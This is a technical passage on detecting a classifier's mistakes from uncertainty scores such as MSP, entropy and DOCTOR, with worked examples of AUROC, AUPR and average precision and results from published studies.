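The result goes back to Chow's rule for abstaining. Franc and colleagues extended it to any fixed classifier, including one that doesn't always choose the best class. They call a score "proper" if it orders inputs by $r(x)$. One minus MSP is proper when the probabilities are true, but entropy is not with three or more classes, as the even split and the scattered prediction show. Granese and colleagues reached the same optimum through hypothesis testing. Their best detector flags inputs that are sufficiently more typical of wrong predictions than of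 right ones, and the ratio that measures this rises with $r(x)$.

The result has three limits. It concerns expected counts, so another score can do better by luck on a finite test set. It holds only if the probability of the predicted class puts inputs in the right order, which isn't guaranteed for real networks. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas Franc and colleagues define $r(x)$ more generally as the expected loss of the prediction. Suppose a network diagnoses a cold in two patients. One has a 40% chance of an allergy instead, and the other a 20% chance of pneumonia. If missing an allergy has a loss of 1 and missing pneumonia is ten times as bad, the expected losses are 0.4 and 2.0. A doctor should therefore look at the possible pneumonia first, but MSP would rank the allergy case as more urgent.

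The proof also shows a flaw in a common argument for entropy and DOCTOR, which is that they use the whole distribution. If the probabilities are true, the way the remaining probability is spread over the other classes has no bearing on whether the predicted class is right, so using it can't improve the ranking and may worsen it. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* makes this argument when it describes DOCTOR as a richer measure than MSP.

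### How loosely entropy tracks the chance of error

Entropy and the chance of error still constrain each other. Fano's inequality gives the lowest chance of error $e$ that a given entropy allows among $K$ classes:

$$H \le h(e) + e \log(K - 1), \qquad h(e) = -e \log e - (1-e) \log(1-e)$$

The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the uncertainty about the true class into two parts. The first is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, which is $h(e)$. The second arises only if the prediction is wrong, which happens with probability $e$. The true class is then one of the $K - 1$ others, and the uncertainty about which one is at most $\log(K - 1)$.

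Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, cite the Hellman–Raviv upper bound, $e \le H/2$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. They also give a second bound, $e \le 1 - 2^{-H}$, which is tighter when $H$ exceeds 1 bit.

With ten classes, a single prediction with an entropy of 1 bit can have any chance of error from about 13.5% to 50%. The chance is about 13.5% if the network gives 0.865 to the predicted class and 0.015 to each of the other nine, and 50% if it splits its probability evenly between two classes. The table gives this range for several levels of entropy.

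| Entropy | Lowest chance of error | Highest chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 5.8% | 11% |
| 1 bit | 13.5% | 50% |
| 2 bits | 34% | 75% |
| 3 bits | 65% | 87.5% |

At an entropy of 0.5 bits, the Hellman–Raviv bound allows a 25% chance of error, more than double the real maximum for one prediction, because the bound also has to cover averages over predictions. If half of a classifier's predictions are certain and half are even splits between two classes, the average entropy is 0.5 bits and the average chance of error is 25%.

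The range of the chance of error at a given entropy widens with the number of classes, because many unlikely classes can add a lot of entropy even when their total probability is small. With two classes, the range is a single value. With a thousand classes, the lowest chance of error at 1 bit falls to about 6.5%, while the highest stays at 50%.

DOCTOR is a tighter guide. Sason and Verdú quote bounds by Cover and Hart for the same sum of squares, which they call the quadratic entropy. If $s$ is the DOCTOR score, then

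$$e \le s \le e \left( 2 - \frac{K}{K-1} e \right)$$

For ten classes and $s = 0.5$, this puts the chance of error between 30% and 50%. A prediction with the same DOCTOR score as an even split between two classes must therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time, but one with the same entropy as that split can be wrong as little as 13.5% of the time.

This makes sense because entropy, DOCTOR and MSP rank inputs in the same way as three members of one family, the Rényi entropies:

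$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_k p_k^\alpha$$

Shannon entropy is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, DOCTOR corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, and MSP is the limit as $\alpha$ grows without bound. A higher $\alpha$ gives the unlikely classes less influence.

All these bounds assume that the network's probabilities are the true ones, and they weaken quickly when they aren't. Granese and colleagues proved a version for DOCTOR that allows for wrong probabilities by adding a slack of $2\sqrt{2D}$ on each side, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. A divergence of 0.01 nats gives a slack of 0.28.

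The bounds also don't determine how often a real network produces the awkward cases. On Gogulapati's network, for instance, MSP had an AUROC of 0.9230 and entropy had 0.9233.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The argument for MSP fails if inputs with the same MSP have different chances of error. The other class probabilities may then help identify which of those inputs are more likely to be misclassified.

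Entropy can detect errors better than MSP even when MSP is calibrated, provided that the remaining probability tends to be more spread out when the prediction is wrong. For example, suppose a ten-class network assigns 0.9 to its predicted class on each of 200 images. On 100 clear images, it gives the remaining 0.1 to a single similar class, and 2 predictions are wrong. The other 100 images are blurred, so it spreads the 0.1 evenly over the other nine classes, and 18 predictions are wrong. The MSP of 0.9 is calibrated because 20 of the 200 predictions are wrong, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it is the same for every image. Entropy is 0.33 nats for the clear images and 0.54 for the blurred ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.72.

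Entropy can also rank a safer prediction as more uncertain. Some training methods make a network leave a little probability on every class, whatever the input. Label smoothing does this by lowering the true class's target slightly below 1 and sharing the difference among the other classes. Suppose a thousand-class network gives 0.95 to one class and spreads 0.05 evenly over the other 999. The entropy is 0.54 nats, higher than the 0.50 nats of a prediction split 0.8 to 0.2. If the thin spread comes only from the training method, entropy ranks a prediction with a 5% chance of error, or less, as more uncertain than one with a 20% chance.

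Theory can't settle which of these cases is more common. Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that the best possible score computed from the logits is the true chance of error given those logits. MSP, entropy and the margin all approximate this unknown function, and only labelled data can show which is closest for a given network.

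### Results from 2016 to 2023

Hendrycks and Gimpel touched on the question in a footnote in 2016. They had also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax probabilities from the uniform distribution, and found that its AUROCs and AUPRs were highly correlated with those of MSP. They called this divergence "similar to entropy". If they took it from the prediction to the uniform distribution, it is the same score in reverse:

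$$\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(p)$$

For a fixed number of classes, a higher divergence always means a lower entropy, so the two give identical curves. The divergence in the other direction would depend mostly on the smallest probabilities and could rank inputs quite differently. The footnote is weak evidence in either case, because correlated results show only that tasks easy for one score were easy for the other. One score could still have been slightly worse on every task.

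In 2021, Granese and colleagues reported that DOCTOR scored very slightly higher than MSP on two of four image sets (0.940 against 0.938 on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 against 0.869 on CIFAR-100) and the same on the other two. Differences this small don't mean much, given the trouble with their MSP variant. Energy did clearly worse than MSP on all four sets, scoring 0.911 on CIFAR-10 and 0.787 on CIFAR-100.

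The largest comparison from this period is by Cattelan and Silva, who tested 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They measured a normalized form of AURC that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. Neither plain entropy nor DOCTOR improved on MSP by more than 0.01 for any network, but the logit margin did for many.

They looked closely at two networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL is accurate, but its scores separate mistakes from correct predictions poorly. The older VGG16 is less accurate, but its scores separate them well. The "tuned" columns show the results after dividing the logits by the temperature that worked best on 5,000 held-out images.

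| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | EfficientNet, tuned | VGG16 | VGG16, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| DOCTOR | 0.449 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.184 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

On EfficientNet, the more a score depends on unlikely classes, the worse it does. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to such networks being underconfident, which can put too much probability on the least likely classes. They suspect that label smoothing and similar techniques are the cause. Entropy should suffer most under these conditions, and it does perform poorly on EfficientNet.

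The tuned columns are more surprising, because the choice of score almost stops mattering. The reason lies in what a low temperature does. For logits divided by $T$,

$$\frac{1 - p_{\max}}{p_{\max}} = \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(k)})/T}$$

When $T$ is small, the runner-up's term is much larger than all the others, and the ranking by MSP approaches the ranking by logit margin. The same happens to entropy, so its tuned result matches the logit margin's on EfficientNet. VGG16 didn't have the problem that tuning fixed on EfficientNet, and the logit margin did worse there than plain MSP. Someone with labelled held-out data would therefore gain more from trying a few temperatures than from choosing between entropy and MSP.

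### The perturbation-consistency study of 2026

Kalita and Singh provide a more recent comparison across several kinds of network. They mainly asked whether a prediction that stays the same when the image changes slightly is more likely to be right. As baselines, they tested MSP, the logit margin, entropy and energy on unaltered images.

Kalita and Singh used four image sets. CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Intel-Scene contain ordinary photographs, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans in four classes. They ran every configuration with three random seeds and evaluated each run on 1,000 images. One family had four convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet. Kalita and Singh froze these networks and trained only a new final layer on each image set. They did the same with three vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Another family had fourteen networks trained from start to finish on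 CIFAR-10, and the last was a mixed group of thirteen frozen networks with new final layers for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average AUROC for each family.

| Family | Runs | MSP | Logit margin | Entropy | Energy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.878 | – | 0.855 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | – | – | 0.904 |
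| Mixed group | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | – | – | 0.778 |

For every family except the convolutional one, Kalita and Singh's summary lists MSP, the margin, their own score and only the best of the remaining scores. Among the transformers, the best remaining score was entropy.

Entropy is behind MSP by 0.006 and 0.013 in the two families with figures in the table. These gaps are small, and they are averages. Kuboyama compared MSP, entropy and the softmax margin on four other networks, and each score was best on at least one. Still, none of these results suggests that entropy should be the default. Kalita and Singh recommend MSP or the margin for finding mistakes on unaltered data, which fits both the theory and the ImageNet results.

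Among the frozen convolutional networks, entropy scored about 0.01 lower than MSP on each of the three sets of photographs but slightly higher on the retinal scans (0.782 versus 0.778). The probabilities were also least reliable on the scans, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 0.115 and 0.135, compared with at most 0.059 on the photographs. One reason is that the training scans were mostly of two classes, while the test set had equal numbers of all four. These results fit the idea that entropy helps when probabilities are wrong, but a lead of 0.004 on one image set is weak evidence for it.

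Energy did much worse, especially on Intel-Scene, where it scored 0.686 compared with 0.892 for MSP. Kalita and Singh attribute this to the newly trained final layers, which leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated. This can't be the whole explanation, because energy also trailed MSP in Granese and colleagues' tests, which used networks without such added layers. The near-tie with high logits suggests a more basic reason, that the level of the logits is a poor measure of how far the top class is ahead of the others.

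The consistency score did worse than MSP in every family. To compute it, Kalita and Singh altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, a little noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. They recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the MSP changed, and weighted the two equally. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 below MSP (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

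They also explain why it added so little. For an alteration to change the predicted class, the winner's logit has to fall and a rival's has to rise by enough, taken together, to close the logit margin. If $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in the logits, this requires

$$z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The margin is already known from the unaltered image, so the alterations can add information only through the size of $\Delta$. Kalita and Singh therefore compared images with similar margins and checked whether the logits moved more for wrong predictions than for right ones. The size of the movement barely distinguished wrong predictions from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the images whose class flipped had small margins, so the margin had already ranked them as doubtful.

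One method that used several versions of each image did beat MSP. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies and took the confidence of the average. For the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. In the mixed group, it only equalled MSP, at 0.865. Where the method helped, the gain came from better probabilities, as the formula for the score was unchanged.

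## Drawing and reading the two curves

The AUROCs quoted so far all come from the same calculation, which uses the entropy of each test prediction (or another uncertainty score) and whether that prediction was wrong. The ROC curve and the precision-recall curve graph the same counts in different ways, and both are simple enough to draw by hand for a small test set.

With wrong predictions as the positive class, both curves use these ratios:

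$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of mistakes that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct predictions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are mistakes. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

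### The procedure on ten predictions

1. Run the classifier on the test set and label each prediction 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
2. Compute the entropy of each prediction and sort the predictions from highest to lowest.
3. Start with a threshold above every entropy, so that the detector flags nothing. Lower the threshold past one prediction at a time and compute the three ratios after each step.
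4. Plot one point per step on each graph and join the points.
5. Compute the area under each curve.

*Uncertainty estimation for time series classification* (Cádiz-Leyton, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues, 2024) used this method to detect mistakes made by networks that classify variable stars by how their brightness changes.

Suppose a three-class network makes ten predictions, and those with the highest, third-highest and sixth-highest entropy are wrong. The table shows every threshold, and its last column gives the share of unflagged predictions that are correct.

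| Flags | Lowest flagged entropy | That prediction | TP | FP | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Right among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.06 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.91 | wrong | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.74 | right | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
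| 5 | 0.66 | right | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.52 | wrong | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.31 | right | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.17 | right | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.08 | right | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.02 | right | 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | – |

The ROC curve is a staircase. Each wrong prediction moves it up by a third, and each right one moves it to the right by a seventh. The first step to the right happens at a height of 1/3, the next two at 2/3 and the last four at 1, so the area is

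$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{1}{3} + 2 \cdot \frac{2}{3} + 4 \cdot 1\right) = \frac{17}{21} = 0.81$$

The precision-recall curve has a sawtooth shape. Flagging a correct prediction lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while flagging a wrong one raises recall and usually precision too. The curve has no natural starting point, because precision is 0/0 when nothing is flagged. It always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate, here 0.30.

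The usual way to compute the area is average precision, which is the mean of the precisions at the steps where the detector reaches a mistake:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{6}\right) = 0.72$$

This is the AUPR-Error. A random score would get about 0.30, the error rate. On a test set as small as this one, its result could be above or below that by chance, but on a large set it would be close to the error rate.

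### AUROC as the ranking of pairs

The 21 in the AUROC is the number of pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The mistake with the highest entropy outranks all 7 right predictions, the second mistake outranks 6 and the third outranks 4, so 17 pairs are correctly ordered. The area under the staircase always equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, point out that this is also the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, which is used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

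An AUROC of 0.81 means that if we pair every mistake with every correct prediction, the mistake has the higher entropy in 81% of the pairs. It doesn't mean that 81% of flags are mistakes or that the detector handles 81% of inputs correctly, and it doesn't describe any particular threshold. It also doesn't depend on how common mistakes are. Replacing each correct prediction with ten copies would multiply both the number of correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs by ten, so the AUROC would stay the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale on which 0.9 or more is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good and 0.5 to 0.6 is a failure, but they call it debatable and imprecise.

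A tied pair counts as half a win. If the predictions with the fifth- and sixth-highest entropies were tied, one pair would change from lost to tied and the AUROC would be 17.5/21, or 0.83. The curve would then take one diagonal step instead of a step right and then a step up. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes two other treatments, which put either all the positives or all the negatives in a tied group first. Both can give a badly wrong AUROC. If every prediction has the same entropy, the score contains no information, but placing the mistakes first gives an AUROC of 1 and placing them last gives 0. The treatment of ties matters for confident networks, because computers can round the entropy of many predictions to exactly zero.

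### Which class is positive

If correct predictions are the positive class instead, the score should also be reversed, for example by using minus the entropy. AUROC stays at 0.81 because it still measures how often a mistake has higher entropy than a correct prediction. Reversing only the labels gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. An AUROC well below 0.5 comes more often from this error than from a score that really ranks the examples backwards.

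The precision-recall curve does change. The detector now works upwards from the lowest entropy, and precision is the share of accepted predictions that are right, as in the last column of the table. This is one minus the selective risk. The average precision over the seven right predictions is

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + \frac{5}{6} + \frac{6}{7} + \frac{7}{9}\right) = 0.92$$

This is the AUPR-Success, and its chance level is 0.70. The same ten entropies give an area of 0.72 or 0.92, depending on which class is treated as positive. If a paper reports an "AUPR" without naming the positive class, readers have to guess which area it means.

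The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate has the same problem, though it is harder to notice. It is a single point on the ROC curve, and lower is better. With mistakes as the positive class, it is the share of correct predictions you flag needlessly when you catch 95% of the mistakes. In the example, reaching 95% means catching all three mistakes, which takes six flags, so the rate is 3/7, or 0.43. With correct predictions as the positive class, as in the convention of Jaeger and colleagues, it is the share of mistakes you accept when you accept 95% of the correct predictions. In the example, that means accepting all seven correct predictions and flagging only the first input, which lets through two of the three mistakes, so the rate is 0.67.

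These are different points on the curve, and neither can be calculated from the other. The first depends mostly on low-entropy mistakes, which are the hardest to detect, and the second mostly on correct predictions with high entropy. One score can do better than another on the first measure and worse on the second.

### Average precision and trapezoidal area

Nearly everyone computes the area under an ROC curve by joining the points with straight lines and adding up the trapezoids underneath. Straight lines are valid for ROC curves because a detector can reach any point on them. If it chooses randomly between two thresholds for each input, with fixed probabilities, its true positive and false positive rates are, on average, the corresponding weighted averages of the rates at those thresholds.

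The same coin toss doesn't give a straight line on the precision-recall graph. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold, the detector has 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and at the next it has 10 true and 30 false. Between these thresholds, each extra true positive comes with 5 more false positives. The precision at 7 true positives is therefore 7/(7 + 15) = 0.32, while a straight line would give 0.40. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) defines the path between two points in the same way, as a random mixture of the two thresholds.

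Straight lines can greatly overestimate the area under the curve when the known points are far apart. In another of Davis and Goadrich's examples, the data have 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the only known point between the ends of the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031.

Average precision avoids this by not interpolating at all. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a common Python library, computes

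$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1}) P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are the recall and precision at the $n$th threshold. Each gain in recall counts at the precision the detector has after making it. The function's documentation warns that the trapezoidal area is a different quantity and can be too optimistic.

Whether the trapezoidal area is too optimistic depends on ties. If a curve for the ten predictions starts at a precision of 1, the trapezoidal area is 0.68, which is below the average precision of 0.72. A cruder score might single out only the first prediction and give the other nine the same value. This discards most of the information, so AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.67 and average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.53. But the trapezoidal area rises from 0.68 to 0.77, which would lead someone using it to conclude that the cruder score was better. The area rises because a long straight line now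 runs from a precision of 1.00 down to 0.30.

Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the documentation of a similar function, adds to the confusion by giving the same formula as scikit-learn but calling the result equivalent to the area under the precision-recall curve. The difference is small for a large test set with few ties, but stating which calculation produced a reported AUPR is still worthwhile, especially when some of the compared scores take only a few values.

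### How the error rate enters precision

Suppose a classifier with error rate $e$ makes $N$ predictions. Then $eN$ are wrong and $(1-e)N$ are right. The detector flags $TPR \cdot eN$ of the wrong ones and $FPR \cdot (1-e)N$ of the right ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TPR \cdot e}{TPR \cdot e + FPR \cdot (1 - e)}$$

The table applies this to a detector that catches 80% of mistakes and needlessly flags 10% of correct predictions.

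| Error rate | Flagged mistakes per 1,000 inputs | Needless flags per 1,000 inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 0.89 |

All four rows correspond to the same point on the ROC curve, so the detector separates wrong from right predictions equally well in each case. But most of its flags are false alarms when the classifier's error rate is 5%, and most are real mistakes when it is 20%.

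The error rate also sets a floor. The worst possible detector flags every right prediction before it reaches a mistake, and *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives the resulting bound. In this notation, the precision at recall $r$ can't be lower than

$$\frac{e\, r}{e\, r + 1 - e}$$

Averaging this floor over all values of recall gives the lowest possible AUPR-Error, $1 + \frac{1-e}{e}\ln(1-e)$, which is about 0.03 for an error rate of 5% and 0.11 for one of 20%. Even a score that ranks every mistake as safer than every correct prediction would therefore seem to improve if the classifier made more mistakes.

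Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) found this problem in real networks in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*. On CIFAR-10, their single networks had an average error rate of 8.0% and an AUPR-Error of 0.482 with MSP as the score. An ensemble of 100 networks had a lower error rate, 6.2%, but also a lower AUPR-Error, 0.439. They concluded that it is hard to tell whether a higher AUPR-Error comes from better detection or a worse classifier.

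They therefore turned to the prediction rejection ratio, a measure that Malinin had proposed in a PhD thesis, and it shows that the ensemble's ranking was not worse. To compute it, they imagined that a perfect expert corrects the flagged predictions, and plotted the remaining errors against the share of inputs flagged. The ratio compares how far the score's curve lies below that of a random score with how far a perfect score's curve does. A little algebra turns it into something familiar. Plotted against the share of inputs flagged, the true positive rate has an area of 1/2 for a random score, $e/2 + (1-e)\,AUROC$ for the score under test and $1 - e/2$ for a perfect one. So the ratio is

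$$\frac{(1-e)\left(AUROC - \frac{1}{2}\right)}{(1-e)\,\frac{1}{2}} = 2\,AUROC - 1$$

The ratios were 0.846 for the single networks and 0.868 for the ensemble, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.923 and 0.934. The ensemble therefore had a higher AUROC than the single networks, even though its AUPR-Error was lower. Comparing AUROCs requires care when two classifiers make different mistakes, but a change in the error rate alone doesn't affect AUROC.

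### The results of the 2016 baseline

The same effect appears in the results of Hendrycks and Gimpel, who tested error detection on nine data sets, each with its own classifier, and used MSP as the score for all of them. Many later papers copied their way of reporting.

For MNIST, they trained a small fully connected network with three layers of 256 units. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a wide residual network, a much larger design for images. For IMDB film reviews, they used a linear classifier whose input was the average of the learned vectors for a review's words. Another linear classifier sorted messages from 15 internet newsgroups by subject, and one-layer networks sorted Reuters news stories into 6 or 40 subjects. The last two tasks were to label each word in a text with its part of speech. They used a three-layer recurrent network, which processes text as a sequence, for the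 Wall Street Journal, and a two-layer network trained on only 1,000 tweets for Twitter.

The table gives all nine results, with chance levels in brackets.

| Data set | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success | Mean MSP when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 0.97 | 0.48 (0.017) | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 0.43 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.95) | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 (0.21) | 0.96 (0.79) | 0.66 |
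| IMDB | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.97 (0.88) | 0.74 |
| 15 Newsgroups | 7.31% | 0.89 | 0.42 (0.073) | 0.99 (0.93) | 0.53 |
| Reuters, 6 subjects | 2.53% | 0.89 | 0.35 (0.025) | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.77 |
| Reuters, 40 subjects | 7.55% | 0.91 | 0.45 (0.076) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.62 |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.68% | 0.96 | 0.51 (0.037) | 1.00 (0.96) | 0.71 |
| Twitter | 12.59% | 0.89 | 0.53 (0.13) | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.69 |

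Among the three image sets, CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC and the highest AUPR-Error. AUROC and AUPR-Success get worse as the image classifier's error rate rises. Hendrycks and Gimpel say this of the areas under the curves in general, but it is not true of AUPR-Error, which increases from 0.43 on CIFAR-10 to 0.62 on CIFAR-100.

The formula for precision shows that a higher error rate raises precision when the true and false positive rates stay the same. When Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network flags its 1,000 most uncertain test images, the true positive rate is 0.60, the false positive rate is 0.06 and the precision is 0.43. With the same two rates and the CIFAR-100 error rate of 20.7%, the precision would be 0.72. Mistakes on CIFAR-100 are harder to separate from correct predictions, but there are four times as many of them.

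AUPR-Success is close to 1 on every row, and this is mostly the classifier's accuracy. On MNIST, a random score would already get 0.98. An AUPR-Success of 0.99 sounds excellent, but it can't be interpreted without the chance level next to it. Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance levels and advised others to report the classifier's accuracy too. Their reason was that a classifier that is always wrong has a perfect AUPR-Error. (Its AUROC is undefined, since it has no right predictions to form pairs with.)

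They tested speech recognition only on out-of-distribution detection, because a transcript can differ from the correct one by any number of edits rather than being simply right or wrong. For that task they also tried a detector with an extra network component trained to reconstruct the input, which raised the average AUROC on noisy or foreign speech from 0.80 to 0.97. They didn't report using it to find mistakes on familiar data.

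Ten years later, the CIFAR-10 AUROCs are similar. Gogulapati's ResNet-18 reached 0.923 with MSP in 2026, and the fully trained networks of Kalita and Singh averaged 0.920. These networks make different mistakes from the 2016 one, so the similar values don't prove that detection hasn't improved, but they do show that 0.93 was not a low baseline. AUROCs are still lower on harder data. Cádiz-Leyton and colleagues' ensembles misclassified between 22% and 32% of the stars in three catalogues, and one minus the averaged MSP had AUROCs of 0.76, 0.86 and 0.82.

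### Which curve suits rare mistakes?

Most classifiers that people use make far more correct predictions than mistakes, and many researchers take this as a reason to prefer the precision-recall curve.

Davis and Goadrich made the usual case for precision-recall curves in 2006. When negatives are plentiful, a large increase in false positives barely moves the false positive rate, so a ROC curve can look close to perfect while most of the flags are false alarms. Precision shows the problem because it compares false positives with true positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrated this with simulated scores. At one point on their ROC curve, a detector had 500 true positives and 160 false positives when the classes were the same size. With ten times as many negatives, the ROC curve didn't change, but the same point meant 1,600 false positives, and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

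They also re-tested programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054, while another program with a lower AUROC, 0.772, had a larger area, 0.106.

In a more extreme case, a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and the score ranks 100 correct predictions first, followed by all 100 mistakes. AUROC is 0.99, because each mistake outranks 9,800 of the 9,900 correct predictions. Yet someone who only had time to check the top 100 predictions would find no mistakes. AUPR-Error reflects this problem better, at 0.31.

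AUROC is computed over pairs that each contain one member of each class, so it isn't quite right to say that it can mislead because the abundant class may dominate its value. This argument is still common, and *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying data with one rare class, repeats it. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) more carefully states that AUROC gives neither class priority but doesn't reflect the absolute number of errors because it uses rates.

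McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, objected that rarity is the wrong reason for choosing between the two areas. They began by writing both in the same form. Set the threshold at the score $u$ of each wrong prediction in turn, and let $F(u)$ be the share of all inputs flagged at that threshold. Then

$$AUROC = 1 - \operatorname{mean}\big[FPR(u)\big], \qquad AUPR = 1 - (1-e)\operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{FPR(u)}{F(u)}\right]$$

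In the ten-prediction example, the false positive rates at the three mistakes are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Their mean is 4/21, so the AUROC is 1 − 4/21 = 17/21. Dividing each rate by the share of predictions flagged at that point (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) and multiplying by 0.7 gives 0, 0.33 and 0.50. The mean of these values is 0.28, so the AUPR-Error is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

Apart from the fixed factor $1-e$, the only difference is the division by $F(u)$. This division gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the list, where the detector has flagged few inputs. McDermott and colleagues proved that when a right prediction is ranked directly above a wrong one, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPR more the higher the pair is.

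The example has two such pairs. Swapping the second and third predictions raises AUROC from 17/21 to 18/21 and AUPR-Error from 0.72 to 0.83. Swapping the fifth and sixth raises AUROC by the same amount but AUPR-Error only to 0.76. AUPR would give more weight to the top of the list even if half of all predictions were wrong.

The choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve should depend on which part of the ranked list matters. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how people will use the system, and when a missed positive could do serious harm, as in early screening for cancer. In screening, the threshold will be low, so the order at the top of the list doesn't affect which positives the detector misses. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and people will check only the top of the list, as when chemists choose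 a few candidate molecules for expensive tests.

They also warn that AUPR can unfairly favour groups in which positives are common, because it gives more weight to improvements near the top of the ranking. They simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1% and improved the ranking step by step, each time choosing the best of 15 random reshufflings. When they chose by AUROC, the AUROC of both groups rose. When they chose by AUPR, the AUROC of the 5% group rose and that of the 1% group fell. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates and closer to the prediction where the rates differed more. In misclassification detection, the groups could be daytime and night-time photographs. If a network misreads many more of the night-time ones, choosing an uncertainty score by AUPR-Error may improve the detection of mistakes in those photographs and neglect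 mistakes in the daytime ones.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPR is better under class imbalance, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. The work cited most often argues for the precision-recall *curve*, which is different from the area under it.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide for doctors and developers, agrees that calling AUROC misleading is unjustified. AUPR tends to be lower when positives are rare because it measures something different. The guide objects to AUPR because it mixes how well a model separates the classes with how useful its decisions are, and leaves unspecified the costs that usefulness depends on.

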